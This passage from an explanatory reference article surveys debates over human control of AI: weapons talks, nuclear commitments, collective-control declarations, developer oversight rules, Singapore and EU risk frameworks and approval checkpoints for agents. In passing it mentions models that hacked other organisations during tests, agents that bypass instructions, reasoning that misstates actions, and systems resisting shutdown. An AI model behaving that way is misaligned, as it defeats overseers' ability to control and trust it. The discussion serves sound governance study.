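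The opponents' other argument is that autonomy could make war less harmful. American diplomats said in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) that states should use the new technologies for humanitarian benefits, and that the technologies can help armies comply with the law. Russia made a similar claim in 2026. This may be true of some systems, since a weapon that recognises a specific type of radar may hit fewer houses than an unguided shell. But this is the accuracy argument again, and outsiders can hardly test its empirical premise here. Armies seldom publish error rates, and public information does not always show how far people were involved in an attack. The ICRC's proposal would keep much of the possible benefit anyway, because it allows autonomous attacks on radars and tanks.

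Some objections concern the legal consequences of a treaty more than the human role. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which contains many of the detailed rules on attacks, and it did not want the word "must" in the elements to bind it to those rules indirectly. It also insisted that nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research and industry or require states to share source code and training data.

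The two sides also disagree about the forum. Russia considers the CCW the best one and any parallel process counterproductive. In a joint statement before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for negotiations with a deadline, and Human Rights Watch accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule to prevent progress. Supporters of a treaty could turn to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. They would probably get stronger wording there, but they would risk losing the main military powers, just as the United States, Russia and China have stayed out of the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

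Reactions to the outcome followed the same division. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Two years may be a long time in this field, because armies can meanwhile buy and deploy weapons that they would later be reluctant to give up.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

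Some states that avoid a fixed human role for conventional weapons have accepted one for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the President's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The United Kingdom and France joined it in a similar statement that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

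The American commitment of 2022 covers the work that informs a decision to use nuclear weapons as well as the decision itself, while the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. The 2022 commitment would keep a human in a role like his. Under the 2024 statement, a state could automate its early warning, pass a false alarm to its president and still say that a human had made the decision.

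A strict rule is easier to accept for nuclear weapons because leaders would very rarely face the decision to use them, and a state whose submarines can survive a first strike does not have to respond within minutes. Conventional forces make many more decisions, and some of their defences work only if they react at once.

All three commitments are political statements. None provides for inspection, and a later government can abandon them without breaking a treaty. Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, took part in none of them.

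## Does "human control" mean a person in each decision or people in charge of AI as a whole?

The nuclear commitments keep a person in one kind of decision. In 2026, many of the politicians, executives and campaigners who called for human control of AI wanted broader control, with people deciding whether companies may build more powerful systems, what capabilities those systems may have, and when to stop.

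The scale of five human roles does not measure collective control, meaning people's control of AI as a whole. Even a human in command does not have this control. For example, a welfare agency in command of its housing benefit model can decide how to use the model and can withdraw it, but has no say in what the developer builds next.

Either kind of control can exist without the other. A country could require a caseworker to approve every benefit refusal, a doctor every diagnosis and a bank employee every loan, yet give no official the power to stop a company from training a model capable of designing new viruses. People there would control each decision but not AI as a whole. Another country could license every large training run and have the power to shut down developers that break the terms, while its welfare agency lets a licensed model refuse claims that nobody reads. That country would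 have collective control, but a refused claimant might never reach a human.

### From Asilomar to Dumfries House

One of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 is an early version of the collective idea. The principles came out of a California conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks. Conn (2017) quotes the principle in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*: "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", to achieve objectives that humans have chosen.

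The word "whether" leaves room for a society to refuse some kinds of AI altogether. But the psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that he could not see what would violate the principle, because people make AI and so have in some sense delegated every decision it makes. He suggested a narrower reading, in which people must have consciously decided which decisions to hand over. For example, the operator of a walking robot has agreed to let it decide where each foot lands.

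Greene expected even this reading to become hard to apply as systems grew more flexible. An employer who asks someone to solve a problem does not need to add that they must not kill anyone or spend all the company's money, because a person understands such limits. With an open-ended machine, Greene asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?"

Governments were still vague about this six years later. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists "appropriate human oversight" among the issues to address, next to fairness and privacy. The United States and China both signed it.

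The texts of 2026 are more specific. In March a coalition published the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the businessman Richard Branson and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice. According to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), they want humans to be able to shut down powerful systems immediately. They also want to halt the race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it has broad scientific consensus and strong public support. The declaration would also bar companies from building systems that replicate themselves or resist being switched off.

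The off-switch that the newspaper demands would work on a whole system, and the halt would apply to systems that nobody has built yet. Neither would have a person check each decision, although that is what the newspaper's heading for these demands, "Humanity-in-the-loop", sounds like.

On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a declaration on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) alongside the UN General Assembly in New York. It followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had hacked other organisations during tests. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* quotes the main demand: "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control."

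The signatories call for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an international institution to set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The thresholds come closest to collective control, because governments would have to respond to what a system can do before anyone complains about its decisions. The declaration does not openly propose slowing AI down.

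Reports differ on how many states joined. The Straits Times list, from about 22 September, includes 20 states and the EU, which the newspaper describes as "Singapore, the European Union and 19 other countries". Counts of 19 leave out Singapore, and counts of 21 countries include the EU as one. The number may have risen since, as the declaration remained open for endorsement. The list included Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China.

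The Dumfries House Principles followed on 4 December. King Charles III had brought AI leaders together in September at Dumfries House, a Scottish estate. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks with participants. Ditchley said the contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, Constantin (2026) reports in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*.

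Some outlets presented this as an agreement between companies and the King, as in Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026). Helping to draft a text is weaker evidence of commitment than signing it, so "participants" is a safer word than "signatories".

### Accountable or in control?

Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings, none of which contains the word "control". The closest is the fifth, "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate."

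The Associated Press reported this as a principle that humans must always be in control of the technology because the "stakes are ultimate". That changes the meaning by replacing accountability with control. It also replaces "where", which limits the principle to certain cases, with "because", which gives a reason for applying it to all of them. A Reuters report, published by The Straits Times as *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), was closer to the original meaning, with humans "retaining responsibility for decisions with the greatest consequences". Constantin also wrote of accountability.

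The mistake is understandable, because many people around the launch talked about control. George Osborne of OpenAI said that developers must ensure "that people are always in control", according to IT-Online (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told a parliamentary committee that week that humans must remain in control of AI. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, took the principles to include a rule that AI "always has to be constrained so that it can't escape", according to LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*.

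Accountability is a weaker demand than control because it concerns who answers for a result, not who can change it. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that happened while she was at work and had no control over the dog. Similarly, a developer could release a system that nobody can stop and still accept liability for whatever it does. That would satisfy a demand for accountability but not a demand that humans always be in control.

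A defender of the principle could answer that accountability produces control, because executives who expect to be held liable for harm will avoid releasing systems they cannot manage. This works for ordinary harms, and it is one reason the Pro-Human signatories want criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophe. It works worst for the most extreme harms. A company cannot fully compensate victims for damage that exceeds its assets, and if AI killed everyone, no court would exist to hold anyone accountable.

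A stricter reading relies on Matthias's point that people are responsible only for what they sufficiently control. If he is right, human accountability cannot "hold" without control, and the fifth principle requires both. But the law often holds people liable for what they do not control, as in the dog example, and the drafters could have written "control" if they had meant it.

The detail beneath the headings suggests that the principles were meant to cover individual decisions. Thesis9, relaying a report by Politico, says that "the accountability principle", presumably the fifth, would let people appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the decisions that matter most, such as those in medicine, the courts, schools or security. This is review on request, the fourth role on the scale. "Ultimate" stakes would then include a prison sentence or a refusal of surgery, and the principle would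 have little to do with preventing the building of dangerous AI.

Infobae, citing The Guardian, reports that under the principles, absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication and attacks on critical systems will require international agreement, and anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held to account. The principles again leave the limits to a future agreement and rely on accountability in the meantime.

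### Why approving every decision might not be enough

Supporters of collective control can argue that some dangers would remain even if every caseworker, doctor or other overseer did the job well.

The first danger comes from systems that are unpredictable or misaligned, pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their rules, so they cannot foresee everything a system will do. As systems become more capable, people may also lose the ability to judge whether a proposed action is safe. The philosopher Susan Schneider told Conn that the usual methods of verification seem to fail for a system vastly smarter than its users. Requiring a person's approval provides no protection if that person cannot tell a good plan from a dangerous one, or if the system acts without waiting for approval. In either case, the last point at which people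 can reliably control the system is before anyone builds or releases it.

The weakest step is the claim that people will be unable to judge. Overseers might use other AI systems to check a plan, or require the system to break it into steps small enough to follow. Nobody has shown that such methods work for superintelligence, which does not yet exist, or that they must fail. The experiments on human oversight give the pessimists some support. In the dermatology study, for instance, physicians never corrected an error that they and the assistant had both made.

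A second danger is concentration of power. The people who oversee an AI system usually work for the organisation that runs it. If a government used AI to find and arrest its critics, a loyal officer could read every file, approve every arrest and meet any test of meaningful human involvement. Rulers have traditionally needed many soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse an order. If AI could replace most of them, a small group would no longer need the others' cooperation. Rules about individual decisions do little to prevent this, because the humans in the loop are the ones abusing the system.

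Collective control could create the same problem, though. An institution able to stop any developer in the world would be very powerful, and a licensing scheme could protect the few companies that already had licences. These risks are a reason to divide the powers to license, inspect and shut down among several bodies, but they do not show that leaving those powers with the companies would be safer.

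Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over society without any AI system rebelling or anyone seizing power. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need human work and participation. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI supplies the labour and the thinking, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests, and voting and consumer choice may become less effective too.

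The process could begin with sensible choices. A welfare agency automates claims because the model makes fewer errors. Landlords automate their letting decisions to cut costs, and tenants use AI advisers because human ones are expensive. Ministers ask a model to draft the housing rules, since only a model can read all the data these systems produce. A person approved each step and could defend it. But the agency can no longer easily go back to processing claims by hand, because its staff have left and its claims now arrive in a form only software can handle. A landlord who gave up automation alone would lose money to competitors.

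Kulveit and colleagues add that the effects can reinforce one another. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on influencing politics and culture, and the resulting laws and attitudes can make it easier to replace people. Case-by-case oversight would not detect this, because no single decision causes people to lose control.

The argument is theoretical and depends on AI replacing human work very widely. States that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison, because they need less from their taxpayers, and many of them are undemocratic. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions can survive when a government stops depending on its citizens' work, provided those institutions are already strong. That favours acting early, though not necessarily through a ban. A government could tax AI profits and pay every citizen a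 share, or reserve some public offices for people.

### Which humans, and what would make anyone comply?

The most common objection is that "human control" doesn't specify which humans. A company's board, the US president and a UN assembly could all exercise human control, but each would use the power differently. About 30 AI industry figures were due to attend the September meeting at Dumfries House, according to The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*. Academics and civil society groups also worked on the principles, but the talks were confidential, so the public could not follow them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the result but told the BBC that companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

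The September declaration gives a clearer answer, since it relies on governments acting through the UN. But 20 states cannot speak for the rest, and governments do not always represent their people. The Pro-Human signatories make public support a condition for building superintelligence, which would give ordinary people a say. They cite a poll in which Americans preferred human control to fast development by eight to one. The poll measured a preference between two broad goals in one country and does not settle who should have the power to shut AI down.

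None of these texts is binding. The Dumfries House Principles are voluntary, and Thesis9 points out that no body checks whether companies follow them. Ditchley says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. The states behind the September declaration call for mandatory tests, but each would have to pass a law to require them, and the governments of the two leading AI powers did not join.

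The texts may still have some effect. Thesis9 argues that campaigners and regulators can quote the principles at a company that later removes any route to a human appeal. Such shaming works better on consumer products, which outsiders can inspect, than on training runs inside a company. Burnham wants to go further and use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to reach an agreement for leaders to ratify in Manchester in November 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there would fill the largest gap in the September list. Politico reports that Burnham thinks waiting until the summit would be too slow.

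The other main reply is that delay also harms people. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told guests at Buckingham Palace that AI could be the ultimate tool for speeding up scientific discovery and was arguably the most viable path to tackling climate change. If a pause delayed a cure for a common cancer by two years, people would die whom the cure could have saved. Hassabis also said the risks were serious and that people needed "time and space to get the science right".

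As a rough calculation, suppose a one-year pause lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, the pause would save an expected eight million lives. It would lead to more deaths than it prevented only if a year of faster AI would have prevented more than eight million deaths, over an eighth of all deaths worldwide in a year.

That makes a pause look worthwhile, but the result depends entirely on the assumed tenth of a point, which no one can measure. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, has estimated a chance above 10% that AI will kill the human race by the end of the decade, while other researchers consider such figures baseless. Even someone who accepts Hubinger's figure might doubt that a pause would reduce the risk, which could rise if careful developers stopped and careless ones continued.

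The benefits lost also depend on what a halt covers. A halt on superintelligence would still let hospitals use the models they have and developers build narrower ones, for instance to design drugs. Only the benefits that require superintelligence would be lost, though nobody knows how large those are.

### What developers tell their models about human oversight

Leading developers have had to tell their models who should be in charge while governments are still discussing the question. Two of these developers publish long documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI maintains a Model Spec, which it revised substantially in September 2025.

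Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI, generally above its own ethical judgement. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it, and people must be able to notice and correct this. Claude can disagree and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it must not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down.

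OpenAI relies more on a chain of command. Its own rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user. The model should have no further goals of its own, and OpenAI specifically rules out self-preservation, evading shutdown and gathering resources. OpenAI also makes a general commitment that humanity should control how people use AI and how its behaviour is shaped.

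OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches both resemble supervision with occasional approval, and neither requires a person to approve every action. When a model works by itself for a long time, OpenAI wants it to stay within a scope agreed with the user, which covers acceptable side effects and when work stops unless the user extends it. Anthropic tells Claude that stopping for approval can take a lot of time, and that it should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices easy to reverse. Claude should take particular care before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

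The documents are also more definite about which humans are in charge, and both give the final say to the company that trained the model. Anthropic explains that it has this role because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, not because it has any special wisdom. It also tells Claude to refuse to help any group, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. This instruction is a safeguard against concentration of power, but Anthropic can rewrite it and has no guarantee that Claude will follow it.

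People outside the chain have much less influence. If a welfare agency used one of these models to handle housing benefit, the agency would be the customer and its caseworkers the users. The model should treat a claimant's letter as information to consider and should not obey instructions in it. Anthropic asks Claude to care about the interests of people in the claimant's position, but they have no authority over what it does.

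## How do frameworks decide how much human involvement a use needs?

On the graduated position, the human role should grow with what is at stake, so software alone can recommend a film but a doctor decides on surgery. Anthropic's advice that Claude keep working but take particular care before destructive actions reflects this position. The EU AI Act applies the same idea by attaching extra duties to a class of high-risk uses. Few people would dispute the extremes, but there is disagreement about the uses in between and about who should decide how much is at stake in them.

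### Singapore's scale of harm

The second edition of Singapore's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), a voluntary guide from the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), set out an early procedure for deciding how much human involvement a use needs. The framework is human-centred in purpose, since it makes people's well-being and safety primary considerations, but it leaves each organisation to carry out the procedure. The organisation estimates how likely a system's decisions are to harm people and how severe the harm would be, then decides how much risk to accept and chooses a human role to match.

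A short official summary, PDPC's *Responsible AI made easy for organisations* (2020), arranges three roles from low to high harm:

- **Human out of the loop.** The AI makes the final decision without human involvement, as a recommendation engine does.
- **Human over the loop.** A person supervises and can take over when the AI meets something unexpected, as a driver does with satellite navigation.
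- **Human in the loop.** A person makes the final decision with the AI's recommendation as input, as a doctor does with a diagnostic tool.

The middle role is close to what the EU's expert group calls "on the loop", though ISCA, Singapore's accountancy institute, describes it as letting people change the algorithm's parameters while it runs. For example, a driver changes a parameter by telling a navigation device to avoid motorways, but takes over by ignoring its instruction to turn left. The in-the-loop role is a strong one because ISCA specifies that no decision takes effect without an affirmative human action.

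Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, uses product recommendations as an example. The harm is that a shopper sees something she doesn't need, and the severity is low because she still decides whether to buy it. The probability "may be high or low", but IMDA chooses human out of the loop either way, so its choice rests on the low severity. The reasoning also depends on the shopper acting as a check on the system. Someone who is refused a benefit can't do this, because she can't ignore the refusal as she could an advertisement.

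The table applies the scale to that example and two others, a housing benefit claim and medical triage (sorting arriving hospital patients by urgency). Only the first placement is IMDA's; the other two are this reference's own, though the PDPC puts medical diagnosis in the category used here for triage.

| Use | What an error does | Severity | Probability | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | A shopper sees something she doesn't want | Low | Low or high | Out of the loop |
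| Benefit claim, model pays | The agency loses money and may reclaim it from the claimant | Moderate | Moderate | Over the loop |
| Benefit claim, model refuses | A tenant may lose her flat | High | Moderate | In the loop |
| Medical triage | A patient waits too long and may die | High | Low, if the model is good | In the loop |

The human role differs between the two benefit rows, although the same model produces both answers. An agency that assessed "benefit claims" as a single use would have to pick one role for both, and so would either make caseworkers approve routine payments or send refusals that no one has read.

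Probability alone can be a misleading measure of risk. Suppose 400 in 1,000 of a shop's recommendations miss, while a triage model wrongly sends one patient in 1,000 to the back of the queue. By probability alone, the shop's system is 400 times riskier, even though the triage error could kill someone. Multiplying probability by severity would correct this only if someone could say how many poor recommendations are as bad as one death. It is safer to base the human role on severity first, and to weaken it for low probability only where people could tolerate the worst outcome.

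A hospital could also let the model raise a patient's priority by itself but let only a nurse lower it. Each patient who moves up would still make others wait longer.

The PDPC says the guide is not for organisations whose commercial software now includes AI after an update. It would therefore not cover a clinic whose booking software gained a triage feature this way, even though the clinic's patients would face the same risk as those of a hospital that commissioned a model.

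### Reversibility, vulnerability, speed and unfamiliar cases

In the second edition, the PDPC clarified that organisations can also consider the nature of the harm, how reversible it is, and whether a given human role is feasible in practice.

Whether an error can be reversed often depends on what other people do before anyone notices it. In its later guidance on AI agents, IMDA contrasts a wrongly scheduled meeting, which is easy to move, with an email to someone outside the organisation. It adds that a change to a database may be hard to undo once it has triggered a contract or a sale. An organisation therefore has to trace the consequences of a decision as well as check whether its software can reverse the action.

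Vulnerability matters because the same error hurts some people more than others. If a housing payment arrives a month late, a tenant with savings is inconvenienced, but a tenant without savings may be evicted. The EU AI Act lists vulnerability, for example due to age or economic circumstances, among the factors for adding uses to its high-risk class. But an agency may have to collect sensitive information to learn who is vulnerable, and it will miss people who don't disclose it. It can avoid this by giving every case the level of human involvement that the most vulnerable people likely to be affected need. For housing benefit, a person would have to approve every refusal, since few claimants have substantial savings or other support.

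When a system acts quickly, the human role during the action can be weak even if the stakes are very high. A handbook chapter on medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a machine-learning robot for eye surgery. Taking the surgeon out of the loop may be safer for some actions, because a person has limited awareness of the device's state at the moment of intervening. The most effective supervision would then be continuous oversight and periodic review afterwards.

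Feasibility is easier to abuse than the other criteria. An agency that has dismissed half its caseworkers can truthfully say that nobody has time to review refusals. But if a decision needs human review and the review isn't feasible, the agency can also choose not to automate the decision.

The last criterion is how much a case differs from those developers tested the system on. Unlike the other criteria, it varies between cases within the same use. IMDA describes how X0PA, a recruitment software company, keeps people responsible for shortlisting and final selection. X0PA also trains recruiters to recognise candidates its agents may misjudge, such as those with unusual career paths or little recorded history. For example, a model tested mostly on people with unbroken careers may give a low score to someone who spent six years caring for a parent. A recruiter can catch this only if she looks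 at low-ranked candidates or the system flags uncertain scores.

### What the European Commission's advisers recommended

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics advisory group published a joint statement on AI. DG Humana, an institute concerned with human dignity and technology, says in its commentary *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) that the Commission called this an unusual step for the two bodies.

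The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* says that traditional guard rails no longer suffice. It recommends that the EU keep its existing legislation strong and let regulation evolve with the technology. Low-risk uses could move faster, while "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments" would need more testing, human oversight and protection. The recommendation does not specify whether a person should approve decisions or supervise the system.

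The word "or" makes the recommendation broad. An AI agent that reorganises a company's internal help pages overnight is highly autonomous, but its mistakes are harmless and easy to undo. Read literally, the recommendation calls for stronger human oversight of this agent, while Singapore's scale does not. The advisers may not have meant to include such cases, since they also favour a proportionate, risk-based approach.

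Listing autonomy as a reason for oversight is also circular. Under Singapore's 2020 procedure, an organisation estimates the risk and then decides how much autonomy to give the system. If autonomy is part of the risk, the estimate depends on the decision it is supposed to inform. An organisation can avoid this by first estimating the risk without human oversight, and then estimating how much of that risk each human role would remove. The second estimate needs evidence about how well overseers perform, because an approver who misses most errors removes very little risk.

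### Approval checkpoints for AI agents

AI agents make these frameworks harder to apply. An agent takes a goal from a user, plans the steps and carries them out with software tools, for example by searching files, updating a database or sending payments. The agent may take hundreds of steps between human decisions.

If an agent takes 200 steps to complete a task, and each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one serious error is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Someone who spent 20 seconds approving each step would need over an hour, and would probably stop reading long before the end.

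In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA tries to find a middle ground between having humans approve every step and having them approve none. The first version came out at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, knew of no other formal framework dedicated to agents at the time. IMDA published a revised version on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June.

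IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale". It instead asks organisations to define checkpoints where the agent must wait for a person's approval. The last column of the table applies IMDA's four kinds of checkpoint to an agent that handles housing benefit.

| Reason to stop | IMDA's examples | Housing benefit agent |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Editing sensitive data; final decisions in healthcare or law | Refusing a claim |
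| Irreversible action | Permanently deleting data; sending messages; making payments | Telling a landlord that the benefit has ended |
| Unusual behaviour | Opening a database outside its work; choosing a route twice the median length | Requesting medical records for a claim that doesn't depend on health |
| Limit set by the user | Purchases above a chosen amount | Back payments above £2,000 |

The fourth kind exists because people who use agents differ in how much risk they will accept. Letting the user set the limit works well for someone whose agent shops with her own money. In a welfare agency, however, the user is a caseworker or manager, so the limit reflects the agency's tolerance for error, not the claimant's.

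Applied strictly, the second kind would constantly interrupt many agents, since much of their work is sending messages and making payments. IMDA allows for this elsewhere by describing arrangements in which only payments above a set amount need approval. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's case studies, goes further with its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which records the agent may use and a ceiling for the total transfer, so one human decision covers the whole payroll. The director has the fifth role on this reference's scale, setting the terms and answering for the result, but here secure hardware also blocks the agent from exceeding those terms.

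An organisation can enforce a checkpoint by writing "ask before deleting files" into the agent's instructions, or by withholding the ability to delete files until a person approves. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA recommends such system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction. It also recommends testing the controls by attempting forbidden actions before relying on them.

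### Keeping approvers alert

In the January version, IMDA warned that automation bias had become a bigger concern as agents became more capable, and asked organisations to audit their human oversight regularly. The May version adds that organisations can track how often people reject or change an agent's actions, how quickly they respond, and whether any individual approver's decisions differ sharply from the norm.

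IMDA says that a low override rate may signal rubber-stamping and that a short response time may signal automation bias or fatigue. As with the official who confirms 99% of outputs, neither figure is strong evidence of poor oversight without a separate check, such as planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

IMDA also wants approval requests to be short and clear about the risk, since few people will read long logs. For complex work, an approver may help more by editing the agent's plan before it starts than by clicking "yes" or "no". For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written reason for both approvals and rejections. If the approver can't be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

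Approvers need relevant expertise too. IMDA gives the example of people who use agents to write software but cannot judge whether the code is robust. It also warns that an agent's written reasoning may not accurately explain what it did, so an approver who reads only that reasoning may be misled.

Asking for approval less often can also reduce fatigue. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, can read files without approval. A user's approval of a file edit lasts for that session, while approval of a shell command (a direct instruction to the computer) is permanent for that project or command. If a later command looks suspicious, an automated monitor triggers a new request, even when the user has approved similar commands. Users see fewer requests and may read them more carefully, but a single click can authorise hundreds of later actions that no person reviews, leaving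 most of the checking to the monitor.

### How much do people let agents do unapproved?

Figures from Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, show how one organisation divided the work. It replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent, having first scored each type of ticket on the severity of an error, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether human review at each step was realistic. IMDA reports the result:

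- **60% of tickets**, such as password resets and access requests, involve no engineer. The agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked for help confirms it or objects. A reviewer audits a cross-section of these tickets biweekly.
- **30% of tickets**, such as failed connections between systems, need an engineer's approval. The agent finds the probable cause and proposes a fix, but cannot carry it out until the engineer signs off.
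- **10% of tickets**, such as security changes, stay with people entirely.

In the largest group, the person affected now gives approval instead of the overseer. An employee can tell whether her new password works, but she is a poor judge of whether she should have access to the payroll files, so an access request needs some other check. Dayos also does not let the agent handle "permission modifications", which could be hard to distinguish from access requests.

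These percentages describe how Dayos assigned the tickets. The case study does not report how often the company's engineers rejected a proposed fix. Dayos also sells the platform on which it built the agent, so it has an interest in reporting a success. The third group may be the most useful part of the example, because Dayos responded to high stakes by keeping the agent out instead of adding an approval step.

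### The organisation that gains does the estimating

Dayos scored its own tickets, and Singapore's 2020 guide lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. The organisation that saves money by automating therefore also estimates the harm automation will do. In the PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases*, the national programme AI Singapore describes developing systems with industry partners that contribute half the resources, and they apparently decide the level of human involvement together. AI Singapore does not mention the people the systems will affect among the parties involved.

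Self-interest can easily influence such estimates. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, find that current methods in industry rely heavily on subjective judgement. These judgements can be honest and accurate, but a manager who wants a "moderate" rating instead of a "high" one can usually get it without falsifying anything.

The PDPC's partial answer is that the commercial risk of deploying AI is proportionate to the AI's impact on individuals. A shop that treats its customers badly will lose them, so it has a reason to estimate harm carefully. Dayos has an even better reason, because its own staff suffer when the agent breaks something. But the PDPC's argument is weakest where people depend most on the decision, as with a benefit claimant, who cannot take her claim to a rival agency.

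Outsiders can do some of the estimating instead. The Ethics Advice Mechanism statement calls for Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them. Legislators can also set the level of human involvement for whole classes of use, as the EU AI Act does. This removes the organisation's discretion, but it treats carefully and carelessly built systems in the same class alike.

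A cheaper remedy is to hold organisations to their predictions. Suppose the welfare agency justifies automatic refusals by estimating that 1% of them will be wrong, and a blind audit later finds that 5% are. If the agency had agreed beforehand to restore human approval when the error rate exceeded 2%, an optimistic estimate would let it refuse claims automatically for only a few months. This works for frequent errors that an audit can detect, but not for rare disasters.

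### Small decisions that add up

A scale that rates one decision at a time can also miss harm that builds up across many. Suppose a fault in the housing benefit model leaves 100,000 claimants £3 a week short. Each error would look minor and few claimants would notice, but together they would lose £15.6 million a year.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite the royal commission on Australia's Robodebt scheme as a documented case of automated decisions causing harm at scale without adequate legal control. Each Robodebt notice was serious enough to need proper human review on its own, so the case is a better example of harm at scale than of minor decisions adding up. With AI agents, harm can also accumulate because one error leads to another. In IMDA's example, an agent makes up an inventory figure, which causes later steps to order far too much or too little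 stock.

The objection is a reason for organisations to assess a system's total effect, but not for people to approve each decision. A caseworker who approved the underpayments one by one might notice only that £3 was missing from a single claim. An analyst who compared a month of payments with the rules would be much more likely to find the fault. For agents, a limit on the total, like Terminal 3's payroll ceiling, can stop a series of small payments that would each pass a checkpoint.

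### Does a right give way when the risk is low?

The graduated position fits the accuracy argument better than the dignity argument. If the state owes a claimant human consideration before refusing her a home, it owes her that consideration even when the model is almost certainly right, just as a court must still try a defendant whose guilt is 99% certain.

Defenders of the graduated position can reply that rights have thresholds too. The dignity argument applies only to decisions that seriously affect someone's life, and Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. For example, nobody has a plausible right to have a human consider which advertisements they see.

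That reply addresses severity but not probability. Article 22 has no exception for accurate systems, so a lender whose model never made a mistake would still need one of the article's three exceptions to let it decide alone. On Singapore's scale, a better model lowers the probability of harm and can therefore justify a weaker human role. The two approaches give the same result for trivial decisions and for serious decisions by unreliable systems, but different results for serious decisions by very reliable systems, which will become more common if models keep improving.

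A framework could accommodate the right to a human decision by assessing the severity of possible harm first. Above a certain level, everyone affected would have that right, however accurate the model was, and the probability of harm would determine only how much extra testing and monitoring the system needed. This would harm people whose claims a caseworker gets wrong but the model would have got right. Guaranteeing human review on request instead would avoid most of that harm, but it would not satisfy the dignity argument.

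## What must developers build and deployers staff?

Whatever role a law or framework gives a caseworker, the developer must build a system that she can check and overrule, and her agency must give her the time, training and authority to do so. The EU AI Act divides the work along these lines for high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education, policing and essential services such as public benefits. Article 14 sets out the developer's oversight duties, and Article 26 covers the deployer's.

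### What the developer must make possible

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, lists what the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
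- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

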